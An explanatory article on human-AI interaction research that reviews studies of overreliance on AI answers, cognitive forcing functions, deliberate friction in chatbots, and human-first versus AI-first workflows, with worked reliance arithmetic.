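# Interface designs that preserve human judgment and agency

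## Judgment, agency and overreliance on AI answers

People now ask AI systems questions they once worked out for themselves, and hand over tasks they once did step by step. How much of the thinking and deciding they still do depends partly on when the interface shows an answer, what it shows beside it, which buttons it offers, and what happens if the user does nothing. Some interfaces are designed to keep users thinking, deciding and able to intervene, for example by asking for the user's own answer before showing the AI's, or by holding back an action until the user allows it. Research on such designs comes mainly from psychology and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. It has older roots in the study of automation, where researchers were already measuring people's reliance on machines in the early 1990s, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to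 build human-compatible AI* (2025).

### Judgment and agency

These designs try to preserve both judgment and agency. Judgment means reaching sound conclusions, including when the AI is wrong or absent. Agency means setting the goal, controlling the process and being able to stop or change it. The vocabulary is not settled. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of the research literature, reserves "agency" for the intention that starts an action and "control" for the means of carrying it out. The broader definition of agency used here includes both, because a user who chooses the goal but cannot stop the work has lost important control over it.

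Suppose the owner of a small shop uses an AI system to pay suppliers. In one version of the software, every payment waits for the owner's click, and the owner can change the amount or cancel. This preserves the owner's agency, but the screen shows only a name and a total, too little information for the owner to notice that a supplier has billed the same delivery twice. Another version shows the order, the delivery note and the invoice side by side. The owner spots the double billing at once, but the payments go out at midnight and the owner has no button to hold them.

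*Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives users the right to accept, reject or modify every AI suggestion, but acknowledges that they cannot make informed corrections without adequate explanations. Having the final choice may not secure agency either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that a user can retain the final choice over something an AI has produced and still not control the action it carries out.

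Judgment and agency need separate measurements. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) grades conversations on a five-level scale of human agency, from an AI that handles the task alone to one that cannot function without continuous human involvement. A conversation can rate high on that scale and still end in a wrong conclusion. The evaluation of *JudgmentLens* (2026), a tool for reading court rulings with AI help, used a questionnaire to record how much control participants felt they had, but did not systematically expose them to known AI errors. Its results therefore concern felt control, which has its own literature and measuring instruments, and provide little evidence about whether readers would have caught a mistake.

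### Counting the errors

The basic measures of judgment compare the AI's answer with what the user did in response. For example, suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases.

| What the user does | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer | 72 (final answer right) | 12 (final answer wrong) |
| Rejects it, final answer right | 0 | 6 |
| Rejects it, final answer wrong | 8 | 2 |
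| Resulting measure | Underreliance: 8 of 80, or 10% | Overreliance: 12 of 20, or 60% |

Overreliance is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, measured as the share of wrong answers accepted. Underreliance is rejecting an AI's answer when it is right, measured as the share of right answers rejected. For example, a user checking an AI's work might correct six of its wrong answers but replace eight of its 80 right answers with wrong ones. The user would finish with 72 + 6 = 78 correct answers, two fewer than the AI alone.

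Final accuracy alone would not reveal this. A user who accepted all 20 wrong answers and rejected only two right ones would also score 78, with overreliance of 100% and underreliance of 2.5%. The rate of agreement with the AI would not reveal it either, because it counts the 72 acceptances of right answers together with the 12 acceptances of wrong ones. Yet Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that among 22 experiments selected for measuring appropriate reliance, 16 reported decision accuracy, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance. An experiment that reports only overreliance can make a design look good when the design merely made people distrust the AI's answers, right and wrong alike.

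The arithmetic generalizes. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *o* the rate of overreliance, *u* the rate of underreliance, and *c* the share of rejected wrong answers that the user manages to put right (here 6 of 8). Then

final accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)*c*

and the user improves on the AI only if (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)*c* is larger than *pu*. If the AI gets 95 cases right and the user's habits stay the same, the user ends at 87, eight points below the AI. The better the AI, the more underreliance costs.

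A more precise count requires knowing what the user thought beforehand. Someone who was going to give the wrong answer anyway, and then sees the AI give it too, is counted among the 12 acceptances even though the AI changed nothing. Many researchers therefore collect a first answer, show the AI's, and let the participant revise. They can then compute two rates that exclude such overlaps: how often people who began wrong switched to a correct AI answer, and how often people who began right kept their answer when the AI's was incorrect. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 experiments used a procedure with more than one step. The drawback is that making people commit to an answer first is itself one of the designs under study, and reliance measured this way may differ from reliance in ordinary use. Another weakness they report is that 20 of the 22 experiments tested lay people or crowd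 workers, often on tasks outside their experience.

These counts don't measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task once the AI is taken away. Measuring it requires a separate set of cases. The user in the table might solve 70 of 100 comparable cases before adopting the AI and only 62 without it a year later. The table would not show this decline, and final accuracy with the AI may have risen over the same year.

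### Why wrong answers get through

Dual-process theory offers one explanation of overreliance. It distinguishes fast, automatic thinking, which takes little effort, from slow, deliberate thinking, which draws on working memory, the small store in which people hold and rearrange information. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people first think that the ball costs ten cents. Those who check find that it costs five. On one common account, fast thinking produces responses all the time, and people deliberate only when something seems to require it. A fluent, confident answer from an AI gives them little reason to deliberate. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, describe a continuing dispute over whether these are two systems at all or whether effortful thinking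 is built out of the fast kind. They also caution against treating fast thinking as the irrational kind, since it underlies expert intuition, and deliberation sometimes only finds reasons for what a person already believed. An interface that makes people think longer may therefore not improve their judgment.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how access to an AI affects people's answers to puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. In their first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. Participants opened the chat on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to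 the AI solved 71% when it was accurate and 32% when it was faulty. Those with access were also more confident than those working alone, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because the planted errors were the answers that fast thinking suggests, and many participants would have made them without the AI. The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Motivation explains part of it. In a later study, paying participants a small amount for each correct answer and giving them immediate feedback raised their rejection of wrong AI answers from 20% to 42%, though they still accepted more than half. They also rejected fewer right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious of the AI.

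People also differ in need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty built the original questionnaire in the early 1980s. According to *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, they wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that separated university teachers from assembly-line workers, then cut these to 18 with almost no change in the ranking of respondents. Some experiments on AI advice use far fewer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used three, including one about liking responsibility for situations that demand a lot of thought. The trait is distinct from intelligence, and in the first study by Shaw and Nave it correlated only weakly with the other traits they measured, including performance on a timed reasoning test. Participants who scored high on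 it opened the chat less often and did better on the puzzles where the AI was faulty, but once they opened the chat, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. The trait seems to have more effect on whether people consult the AI than on what they do with its answer. It also bears on who benefits in the experiments on forced reflection.

### Performance after the AI is gone

Overreliance harms people while they are using the AI. The best evidence of harm afterwards comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomized experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In each experiment, one group solved problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar, while a control group solved them without it. Both groups then faced three test problems with no help. Participants could skip any problem,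 and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and then the AI group lost access to its assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5, without warning. According to the project page, the AI group solved 57% of the test problems and the control group solved 73%. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%. There was no pretest, so the participants who finished in each group may have differed in skill. Also, only the AI group had to adjust to a changed screen.

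In the second experiment, with 667 people, Liu and colleagues dealt with both problems by adding three pretest questions and giving the controls a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared at the same moment as the AI. The gap shrank but remained, at 71% for the AI group against 77% for the controls. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. Among people who had solved every pretest question, the AI group still trailed, with 78% against 85%.

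The third experiment tested reading comprehension in 168 people, after exclusions from an initial 201. They answered five questions about pairs of short texts, then three more without help. The AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%, with skip rates of 8% and 1%.

Skipped problems counted as wrong answers. Subtracting the skips suggests that about half of the gap in each experiment comes from people giving up and half from people trying and failing. Liu and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that quick answers reset people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort then feels excessive.

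The most suggestive result for designers is also the least secure. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the controls. But participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. The few who reported not using it at all solved 89%, well above the controls, though the AI can hardly have taught them anything. Self-selection must therefore explain part of the pattern, even though the groups had scored about equally on the pretest.

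The experiments lasted minutes and tested people immediately afterward, so they don't show whether the loss persists or builds up. In a chess training study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, the learning gap left by on-demand AI help was still there weeks after training ended. This makes it less likely that the loss is only temporary, at least when people are trying to learn a skill.

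### Where a design can step in

Liu and colleagues expect little benefit from interface changes such as limiting time spent with an AI or having it ask questions instead of answering, because users will still be tempted to hand over the work. Whether the researchers are right depends on what each design does and when it does it.

Before showing an answer, the shop owner's software could ask the owner what the bill should come to, or impose a short wait. It could show several possible readings of a disputed invoice, or the documents themselves, instead of a verdict. Once an answer is on the screen, a second AI could argue against that answer. If the software is an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, it could also set out its plan in advance, stop for approval before moving money, and let the owner take over partway through.

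The last chance to intervene comes after a decision has taken effect, and the person who needs it may never have seen the interface. A supplier whose invoice the software has wrongly refused needs contestability, meaning a way to challenge the refusal and someone with the power to reverse it. The owner's approval prompts don't give the supplier either.

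## Cognitive forcing functions and deliberate friction

Doctors tried to interrupt their own snap judgments long before anyone tried the method on people using AI. A doctor in a busy emergency department can recognize a pattern, settle on the wrong diagnosis and stop looking. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency medicine and are highly preventable. Croskerry proposed that clinicians learn to watch their own thinking and develop routines for catching such errors.

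A cognitive forcing function is a step built into a decision that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person reason. In a hospital, it may be a checklist, a diagnostic time-out (a planned pause to reconsider the diagnosis), or a requirement that the doctor explicitly rule out an alternative. The TWED checklist, described in *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, takes its name from four prompts: threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors. A doctor who feels sure that a feverish patient has flu would have to consider what else could cause the fever, whether the evidence is strong enough, and what might be swaying the decision. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) included forcing functions in a review of the major strategies against bias in medicine and the social sciences.

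The medical results are modest. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies and found small improvements. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' decisions in case scenarios, but in another experiment, training students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors. Most research on how clinicians think comes from experiments and simulations, according to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, so even the positive results may not hold in a hospital ward.

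People may click through a compulsory step without giving it much thought. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomized trial of an on-screen checklist called SLOW. Doctors and medical students worked through ten short cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. After each case, half of them had to consider whether they were sure, what might be lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. They got 2.8 cases right on average, against 3.1 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis included only 76 of the 300 people recruited, and the researchers had wanted about 168, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. But the checklist group also took only slightly longer, 1,472 seconds against 1,359, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether people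 had simply clicked through. In separate interviews, people who tried the checklist while thinking aloud liked it and felt it had made them more thoughtful.

### The founding experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. In several experiments, people kept accepting an AI's wrong answers even when shown explanations that designers had hoped would help them spot its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely work through each explanation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. Better explanations would then do little to help.

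The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed the answers of 199. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavor. They chose the ingredient to remove and its replacement from separate lists of about ten. A simulated AI offered its top replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor. It was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and proposed replacing a different one, so participants could notice the mistake by looking carefully at the photograph.

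Each participant worked through two blocks of questions, usually with a different interface in each. Some blocks had no AI. In others, the suggestion and its explanation appeared at once, sometimes with a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining blocks used one of three forcing designs:

- The suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it.
- The participant answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could update the answer.
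- The participant waited 30 seconds, while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image, and then saw the suggestion.

None of the three designs in this experiment required people to consider why the AI might be wrong, although Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) later described the experiment that way. Buçinca and colleagues expected the designs to encourage this thinking indirectly, because a person who had to wait would form a guess and then check the explanation against it, and a person whose own answer differed from the AI's would want to know why.

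| Share of answers that were right | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Ingredient to remove, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Complete replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Complete replacement, all cases | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw ordinary explanations had almost no success finding the right ingredient. Cognitive forcing functions more than tripled their success rate, but reversed less than half of the drop caused by the wrong AI. Overreliance in choosing the ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. People also made more correct choices with forcing when selecting the complete replacement, which is much harder, but the drop in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant.

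Across all cases, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. People using either kind of AI interface did better than people working alone, but worse than the AI would have done alone. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from thinking first, waiting or having to ask.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests instead that forcing may have worked because it made the task harder. On this view, people use an explanation when it saves them effort, and on an easy task it saves too little to be worth reading. The difficulty ratings give this idea little support. Participants rated the task almost equally difficult with forcing (2.84 on a five-point agreement scale) and with ordinary explanations (2.86).

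Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median of a four-question measure of need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing produced similar gains in finding the ingredient, from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% among people low in it. For the complete replacement, success rose from 2% to 11% in the high group, while the low group's change from 3% to 6% was not significant. The researchers concluded that forcing benefits people high in need for cognition more and could widen the gap between the groups. Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because they tested each group separately and did not test whether the gains differed.

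Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations. Trust and preference were also slightly lower, but not significantly so across all participants. The differences were significant only among people high in need for cognition, the group with the clearest gains from forcing. Their ratings fell from 3.89 to 3.56 for trust and from 3.75 to 3.44 for wanting to use the system often. Ratings from people low in need for cognition barely changed.

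The paper's best-known claim, that people dislike the designs that help them most, rests largely on a correlation: people who did well when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. But catching an AI in several mistakes is a good reason to trust it less, whatever the interface, so the causation could easily run the other way.

### When forcing pays

The AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases, and cognitive forcing raised accuracy on those by 19 points. That alone should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. Forcing must have offset the rest of the gain by leading people away from correct answers when the AI was right.

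This trade-off has a simple form, with *p* again standing for the AI's accuracy. Compared with an ordinary interface, suppose that forcing raises the user's accuracy by *g* on cases where the AI is wrong, and lowers it by *l* on cases where the AI is right. Over all cases, the net effect on accuracy is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*

which is positive only while *p* is below *g* / (*g* + *l*).

In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, *p* was 0.75 and *g* was 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.19. The researchers gave no separate accuracy for cases where the AI was right, but the net effect of 0.57 − 0.56 = 0.01 implies it:

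0.25 × 0.19 − 0.75*l* = 0.01, so *l* = 0.05

The break-even point is then 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.05), or about 0.79. If the AI is more accurate than that, forcing would lower the user's overall accuracy. At 95% AI accuracy, the drop would be 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.038, or nearly four extra mistakes per hundred cases.

These numbers are illustrative, because they come from adjusted averages rounded to the nearest point and nobody tested the loss directly. The break-even point would drop to 0.75 if the true net effect were zero instead of 0.01, and rise to 0.84 if it were 0.02. It is only 0.56 when calculated from the figures for the complete replacement, where forcing did slightly worse overall. There is also no reason to expect *g* and *l* to stay fixed as the AI changes. People who rarely see an AI fail may become harder to alert, or less inclined to overrule it when it's right.

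The form of the trade-off is more reliable than the numbers, and it suggests two situations in which forcing can make sense with a very accurate AI. One is when missing an AI's mistake is much worse than overriding a correct answer. If it is *k* times as bad, the gain becomes (1 − *p*)*gk*, and with the illustrative figures and a 95% accurate AI, forcing is worthwhile once *k* exceeds 5. In the shop from the previous section, paying a fraudulent $10,000 invoice may well be five times as bad as delaying a genuine one for a day.

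The other situation is when the software can identify which cases are risky. Buçinca and colleagues suggested using forcing only on the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, taking the AI's uncertainty into account. The benefit then depends on the AI's accuracy on those cases. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on the cases it marks as uncertain. Forcing on the uncertain cases alone would gain 0.4 × 0.19 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.046, or between four and five extra right answers per hundred of these cases. This gain depends on the AI marking the cases it is likely to get wrong, because its confident mistakes would go through with no forcing.

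### Questions about an AI's plan

Choosing an ingredient takes one judgment, but much AI output is longer and takes more than one. For example, a system that writes a report may first show a plan of the steps it will follow. A user who approves a plausible plan without checking it can be misled as badly as one who accepts a wrong answer. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would help.

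In their online experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had prepared all the material in advance and planted a flaw in three of the plans: a wrong step in one, a missing step in another, and irrelevant steps in the third. Each flaw carried over into the draft. Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. One group then answered a question about what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked to proceed. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted flaws.

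Participants overrelied, meaning they accepted flawed work, least often when given questions about assumptions and most often when given "what if" questions. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from participants who got no questions. The experiment therefore did not establish that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

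A more serious problem is that the accuracy results contradict each other. In the raw counts, people who answered questions about assumptions were the most accurate at telling flawed work from sound work. Ghosh and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between participants and between tasks. In the model, the same group was the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for people with no questions and 58% for those with "what if" questions. People also did worse on flawed work than on sound work in the raw counts but better in the model.

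Two such reversals suggest that right and wrong answers were swapped somewhere between the counts and the model. If so, the 33% is an error rate, and the model's results would favor the questions about assumptions. That is an inference, however, and Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, although their figures point in opposite directions. Until someone resolves the conflict, the accuracy result is poor evidence either way.

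Participants in the assumptions group also saw more material about the plan than those who answered "what if" questions. For each step, GPT-4o had written specific candidate assumptions and one distractor, and participants could choose from these or write their own. The "what if" questions came from a fixed template. The extra material could have helped the assumptions group whether or not thinking about assumptions is the better exercise.

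Participants did not clearly prefer either kind of question. According to the paper's abstract, users found "what if" questions more helpful, but the ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly. People who answered both kinds gave the highest helpfulness ratings, but their overreliance did not fall significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both kinds, six preferred the questions about assumptions and four preferred "what if".

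Other recent results are just as uneven. In *Investigating Interaction Friction in Generative AI*, Malaguti, Karran and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary chatbot with versions that added a summary or a form. The additions did not significantly change how useful people found the chatbot, how much mental effort they reported or how well they did the task. However, Ghosh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sander de Jong and others that reduced overreliance by leaving out part of the AI's explanation so that users had to work out the rest. Raees and Papangelis describe the results of attempts to improve reliance on AI as mixed overall. The 2021 experiment is still good evidence that forcing can help people catch an AI's mistakes, but it does not reliably predict how much a new forcing design will help on a different task.

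### Friction in ordinary chatbots

Deliberate friction is any effort, delay or limit that designers add to change how a person uses a tool, and a forcing function is one form of it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) cites a 2016 paper by Anna Cox and colleagues, who argued that small obstacles, or "microboundaries", can interrupt automatic behavior and give people a moment to reflect. Designers have since tried time limits, reminders of the user's goals and delayed access on phones and social media. These measures have reduced mindless scrolling but have also annoyed people.

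Friction is harder to use well in a tool for work. If it makes someone give up on a social media app, it may have served its purpose, but a person using a chatbot to write a letter still needs the letter. One account of reliance on AI holds that people weigh the effort of doing a task against the benefit of handing it over. If so, making the AI's answer slower to get or harder to copy should make people more inclined to do the work themselves. Friction can also direct effort into the task, for instance by supplying material that the user must turn into an answer. Chen and Gero count friction as productive only when the added effort goes into the task, the user's own reasoning, or the AI's content.

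To compare designs, Chen and Gero collected 73 examples of friction from 24 papers. Most examples required the user to contribute, restricted access to something, or changed the form of the system's output. The researchers built two chatbots for each of these three kinds of friction and tested all six on 24 people. Each participant also used an ordinary chatbot and wrote once without AI. Each time, they wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words on a general topic such as nuclear power. Participants later did 50 sums to clear their short-term memory, wrote down as much as they could remember of each paragraph, and tried to identify one of their own sentences among three others.

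| Friction | Added sense of ownership (five-point scale) | Better recall of own text | Better recognition of own sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies only with questions | +2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt of at least 20 words, reply about half as long | +1.92 | Yes | No |
| Replies of one sentence | +1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Reply visible for 15 seconds at a time | +1.21 | Yes | No |
| User drafts an answer before the reply | +1.04 | No | No |
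| Reply visible only while holding four keys | +1.00 | Yes | No |

The table compares the six designs with the ordinary chatbot, for which ownership (the feeling that a piece of work is one's own) averaged only 2.00. All six also raised workload and took longer to use. Users took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and requiring long prompts more than doubled that.

Chen and Gero suggest that the benefit depends on how much of the final text users have to put together themselves. The only two designs that improved recognition were the ones that never supplied a paragraph ready to use. Drafting an answer first got people to state their own ideas, but the chatbot could then turn those ideas into finished prose for them to copy. This may be why it did nothing significant for memory, though the designs differed in other ways too. (The next section deals with designs in which the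 user's own contribution unlocks the AI's answer.)

When writing short paragraphs that needed no outside knowledge, people without AI felt more ownership and remembered more than people using any of the six designs, and on average they finished sooner. The case for friction is stronger where the AI contributes something the user can't easily supply, but these tasks did not test that. Chen and Gero also planted no errors and did not grade the paragraphs, so their results concern involvement and memory, not whether friction helps people notice when an AI is wrong.

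### How friction fails

People find ways around deliberate friction. To prevent padding, the design that required long prompts did not count repeated words toward the minimum. One participant padded anyway, with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text into new prompts. Both got their answers without doing the extra thinking. With other designs, users hardly need a workaround. When the AI's suggestion is behind a button, they can click at once, and a participant in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues could move on after answering about a single step of the plan.

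Friction can also make people spend effort on the interface instead of the task. Holding down four keys took both hands, and one participant could not scroll through the text properly while doing it. When a reply disappeared, another participant had to focus on coping with the lost information instead of on what to write. Chen and Gero had already dropped some ideas for this reason, including shaking text, random capital letters and long delays. They thought a long wait was out of proportion in a conversation of short exchanges. The 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues used may suit a single medical or financial decision much better than one of many messages in a chat.

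Friction is least worthwhile when the user is already thinking. One of Chen and Gero's participants had decided what to argue and wanted supporting information, but the chatbot kept asking questions. Others preferred to write first and use the AI only to edit. Questions that help someone who has not formed a view only make these users repeat work. Many participants wanted a chatbot that could switch between questions and direct answers, or friction that they could turn on and off. An off switch spares people who don't need the friction, but it also lets people skip it when they are most tempted to let the AI think for them. A later section discusses whether software could instead adapt friction to each person.

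The least studied danger is habituation, in which people respond less to something as they encounter it repeatedly. A question that makes someone stop and think at first may become one they click through without thinking within a week. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. The average session in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues took 15 minutes, and sessions in the other two took about an hour. The closest evidence comes from the SLOW trial, in which a compulsory checklist added no significant time. This suggests that people may skim a prompt from the start, but not that they gradually stop reading it. The same worry applies to the approval prompts of AI agents, which may appear many times a day. Once users stop reading a forcing prompt, it still delays them but no longer makes them more accurate when the AI is wrong or less accurate when it is right.

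## Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

One way to make people think about a question is to ask for their answer before showing them the AI's. In this human-first workflow, the user records a judgment, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. In an AI-first workflow, the user sees the AI's answer from the start and records only one judgment. Buçinca and colleagues included a human-first design among their three forcing functions and did not detect a difference between its effect and those of the other two. Other researchers have compared the two workflows directly, sometimes with professionals doing a version of their usual work.

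Users who make a judgment first can compare the AI's answer with it. Suppose the shop owner expects a delivery to cost about $400, and the software then reads the invoice as $600. The difference gives the owner a reason to look for an extra charge. An owner who sees $600 first may find it plausible and never work out a separate figure.

An answer seen first can also become an anchor, pulling later judgments toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people start from a number they have just seen and adjust away from it, but not far enough. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) draws on a later theory in which adjusting takes effort, so people balance accuracy against time and stop when they reach a value that seems plausible. In the paper's experiment, people with more time to decide anchored less on an AI's answer, even though it was on the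 screen from the beginning. Some of the benefit of judging first may therefore come from the extra time it allows.

Rastogi and colleagues also give a simple model of the bias. Suppose there are two possible answers, such as "fraudulent" and "genuine". Let *E* be how strongly the evidence favors the first answer over the second, *A* how strongly the AI's output favors it, and *P* how strongly the person favored it beforehand, all expressed as odds. The person chooses the first answer if

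*E*<sup>α</sup> × *A*<sup>β</sup> × *P*<sup>γ</sup> > 1

A rational person has all three exponents equal to 1. In anchoring, β is above 1, so the AI's output counts for too much. Suppose the documents favor "genuine" by 4 to 1, the AI's warning should count 3 to 1 for "fraudulent", and the owner has no prior leaning. The owner's odds of fraud should be 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, and the owner correctly pays the invoice. If β is 1.5, the odds become 1/4 × 3^1.5 ≈ 1.3, and the owner refuses to pay.

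The same model represents confirmation bias as a γ above 1, which gives too much weight to the person's prior belief. People who have just committed to an answer may be more prone to this bias, so human-first workflows could replace one bias with another. Experiments are needed to determine which does more harm.

### Weight of advice

When the judgment is a number, researchers often measure how far advice moved it:

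weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a person's initial estimate is 40, the AI's is 60 and the person's final estimate is 50, the weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The value is negative if they moved away from the advice and above 1 if they overshot it.

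*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people typically move about 30% of the way toward advice, though general practitioners using an AI to assess cancer risk moved 54% of the way. Neither shift is an error in itself, because moving halfway makes sense when two estimates are independent and equally reliable, and a more reliable adviser deserves more weight.

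Computing the weight of advice requires an initial judgment. Suppose someone in an AI-first workflow sees an estimate of 60 and answers 50. The weight is 0.5 if they would have said 40 on their own, 0.75 if they would have said 20, and 0 if they would have said 50. The measure is also undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, because its denominator is the difference between the two.

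Some researchers use a version of the formula whose result always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. This version ignores the direction of the move. A person who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and retreats to 20 has a weight of −1 on the original formula but 0.33 on this one, the same as someone who moved a third of the way toward the advice.

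Rosbach and colleagues collected the missing initial judgment in a separate session. They had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the estimates with an AI's prediction on the screen. In a statistical model of the second set of estimates, the person's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. With a 10-second countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

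The 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and both the AI's predictions and the second estimates depended on what was in the images, so a pathologist who ignored the AI could still end up closer to it the second time. No group repeated the task without AI, so the size of this effect is unknown. The AI's influence was also useful on balance. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, participants followed it from a correct judgment about whether a sample passed the 25% threshold for a genetic test to a wrong one. In 29, they followed it from a wrong judgment to a correct one. Because everyone saw the AI's prediction before making the second estimate, the experiment does not show whether human-first work would have prevented the 38 errors or kept the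 29 corrections.

### Radiologists and physicians

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, which runs pet healthcare services. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output along with the X-ray. The other eight made provisional diagnoses, then saw the output and could revise them. The researchers judged accuracy against the majority view of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labeled each image earlier.

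| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The "clearer findings" are the ones the researchers expected radiologists to disagree about least. The difference in overall agreement was statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy and usefulness were not.

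A finding with 59% confidence should look much like one with 61%, so comparing findings just below and just above the flagging threshold gives a closer look at anchoring. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. In the human-first group, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. Since that group hardly ever changed a diagnosis after seeing the flags, most of its jump must reflect real differences between the X-rays. The flags therefore account for roughly the other 13 points in the AI-first group. The effect came mostly from less serious findings. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it about equally often, at 67% and 65%, though the researchers decided on this comparison only after seeing the main results.

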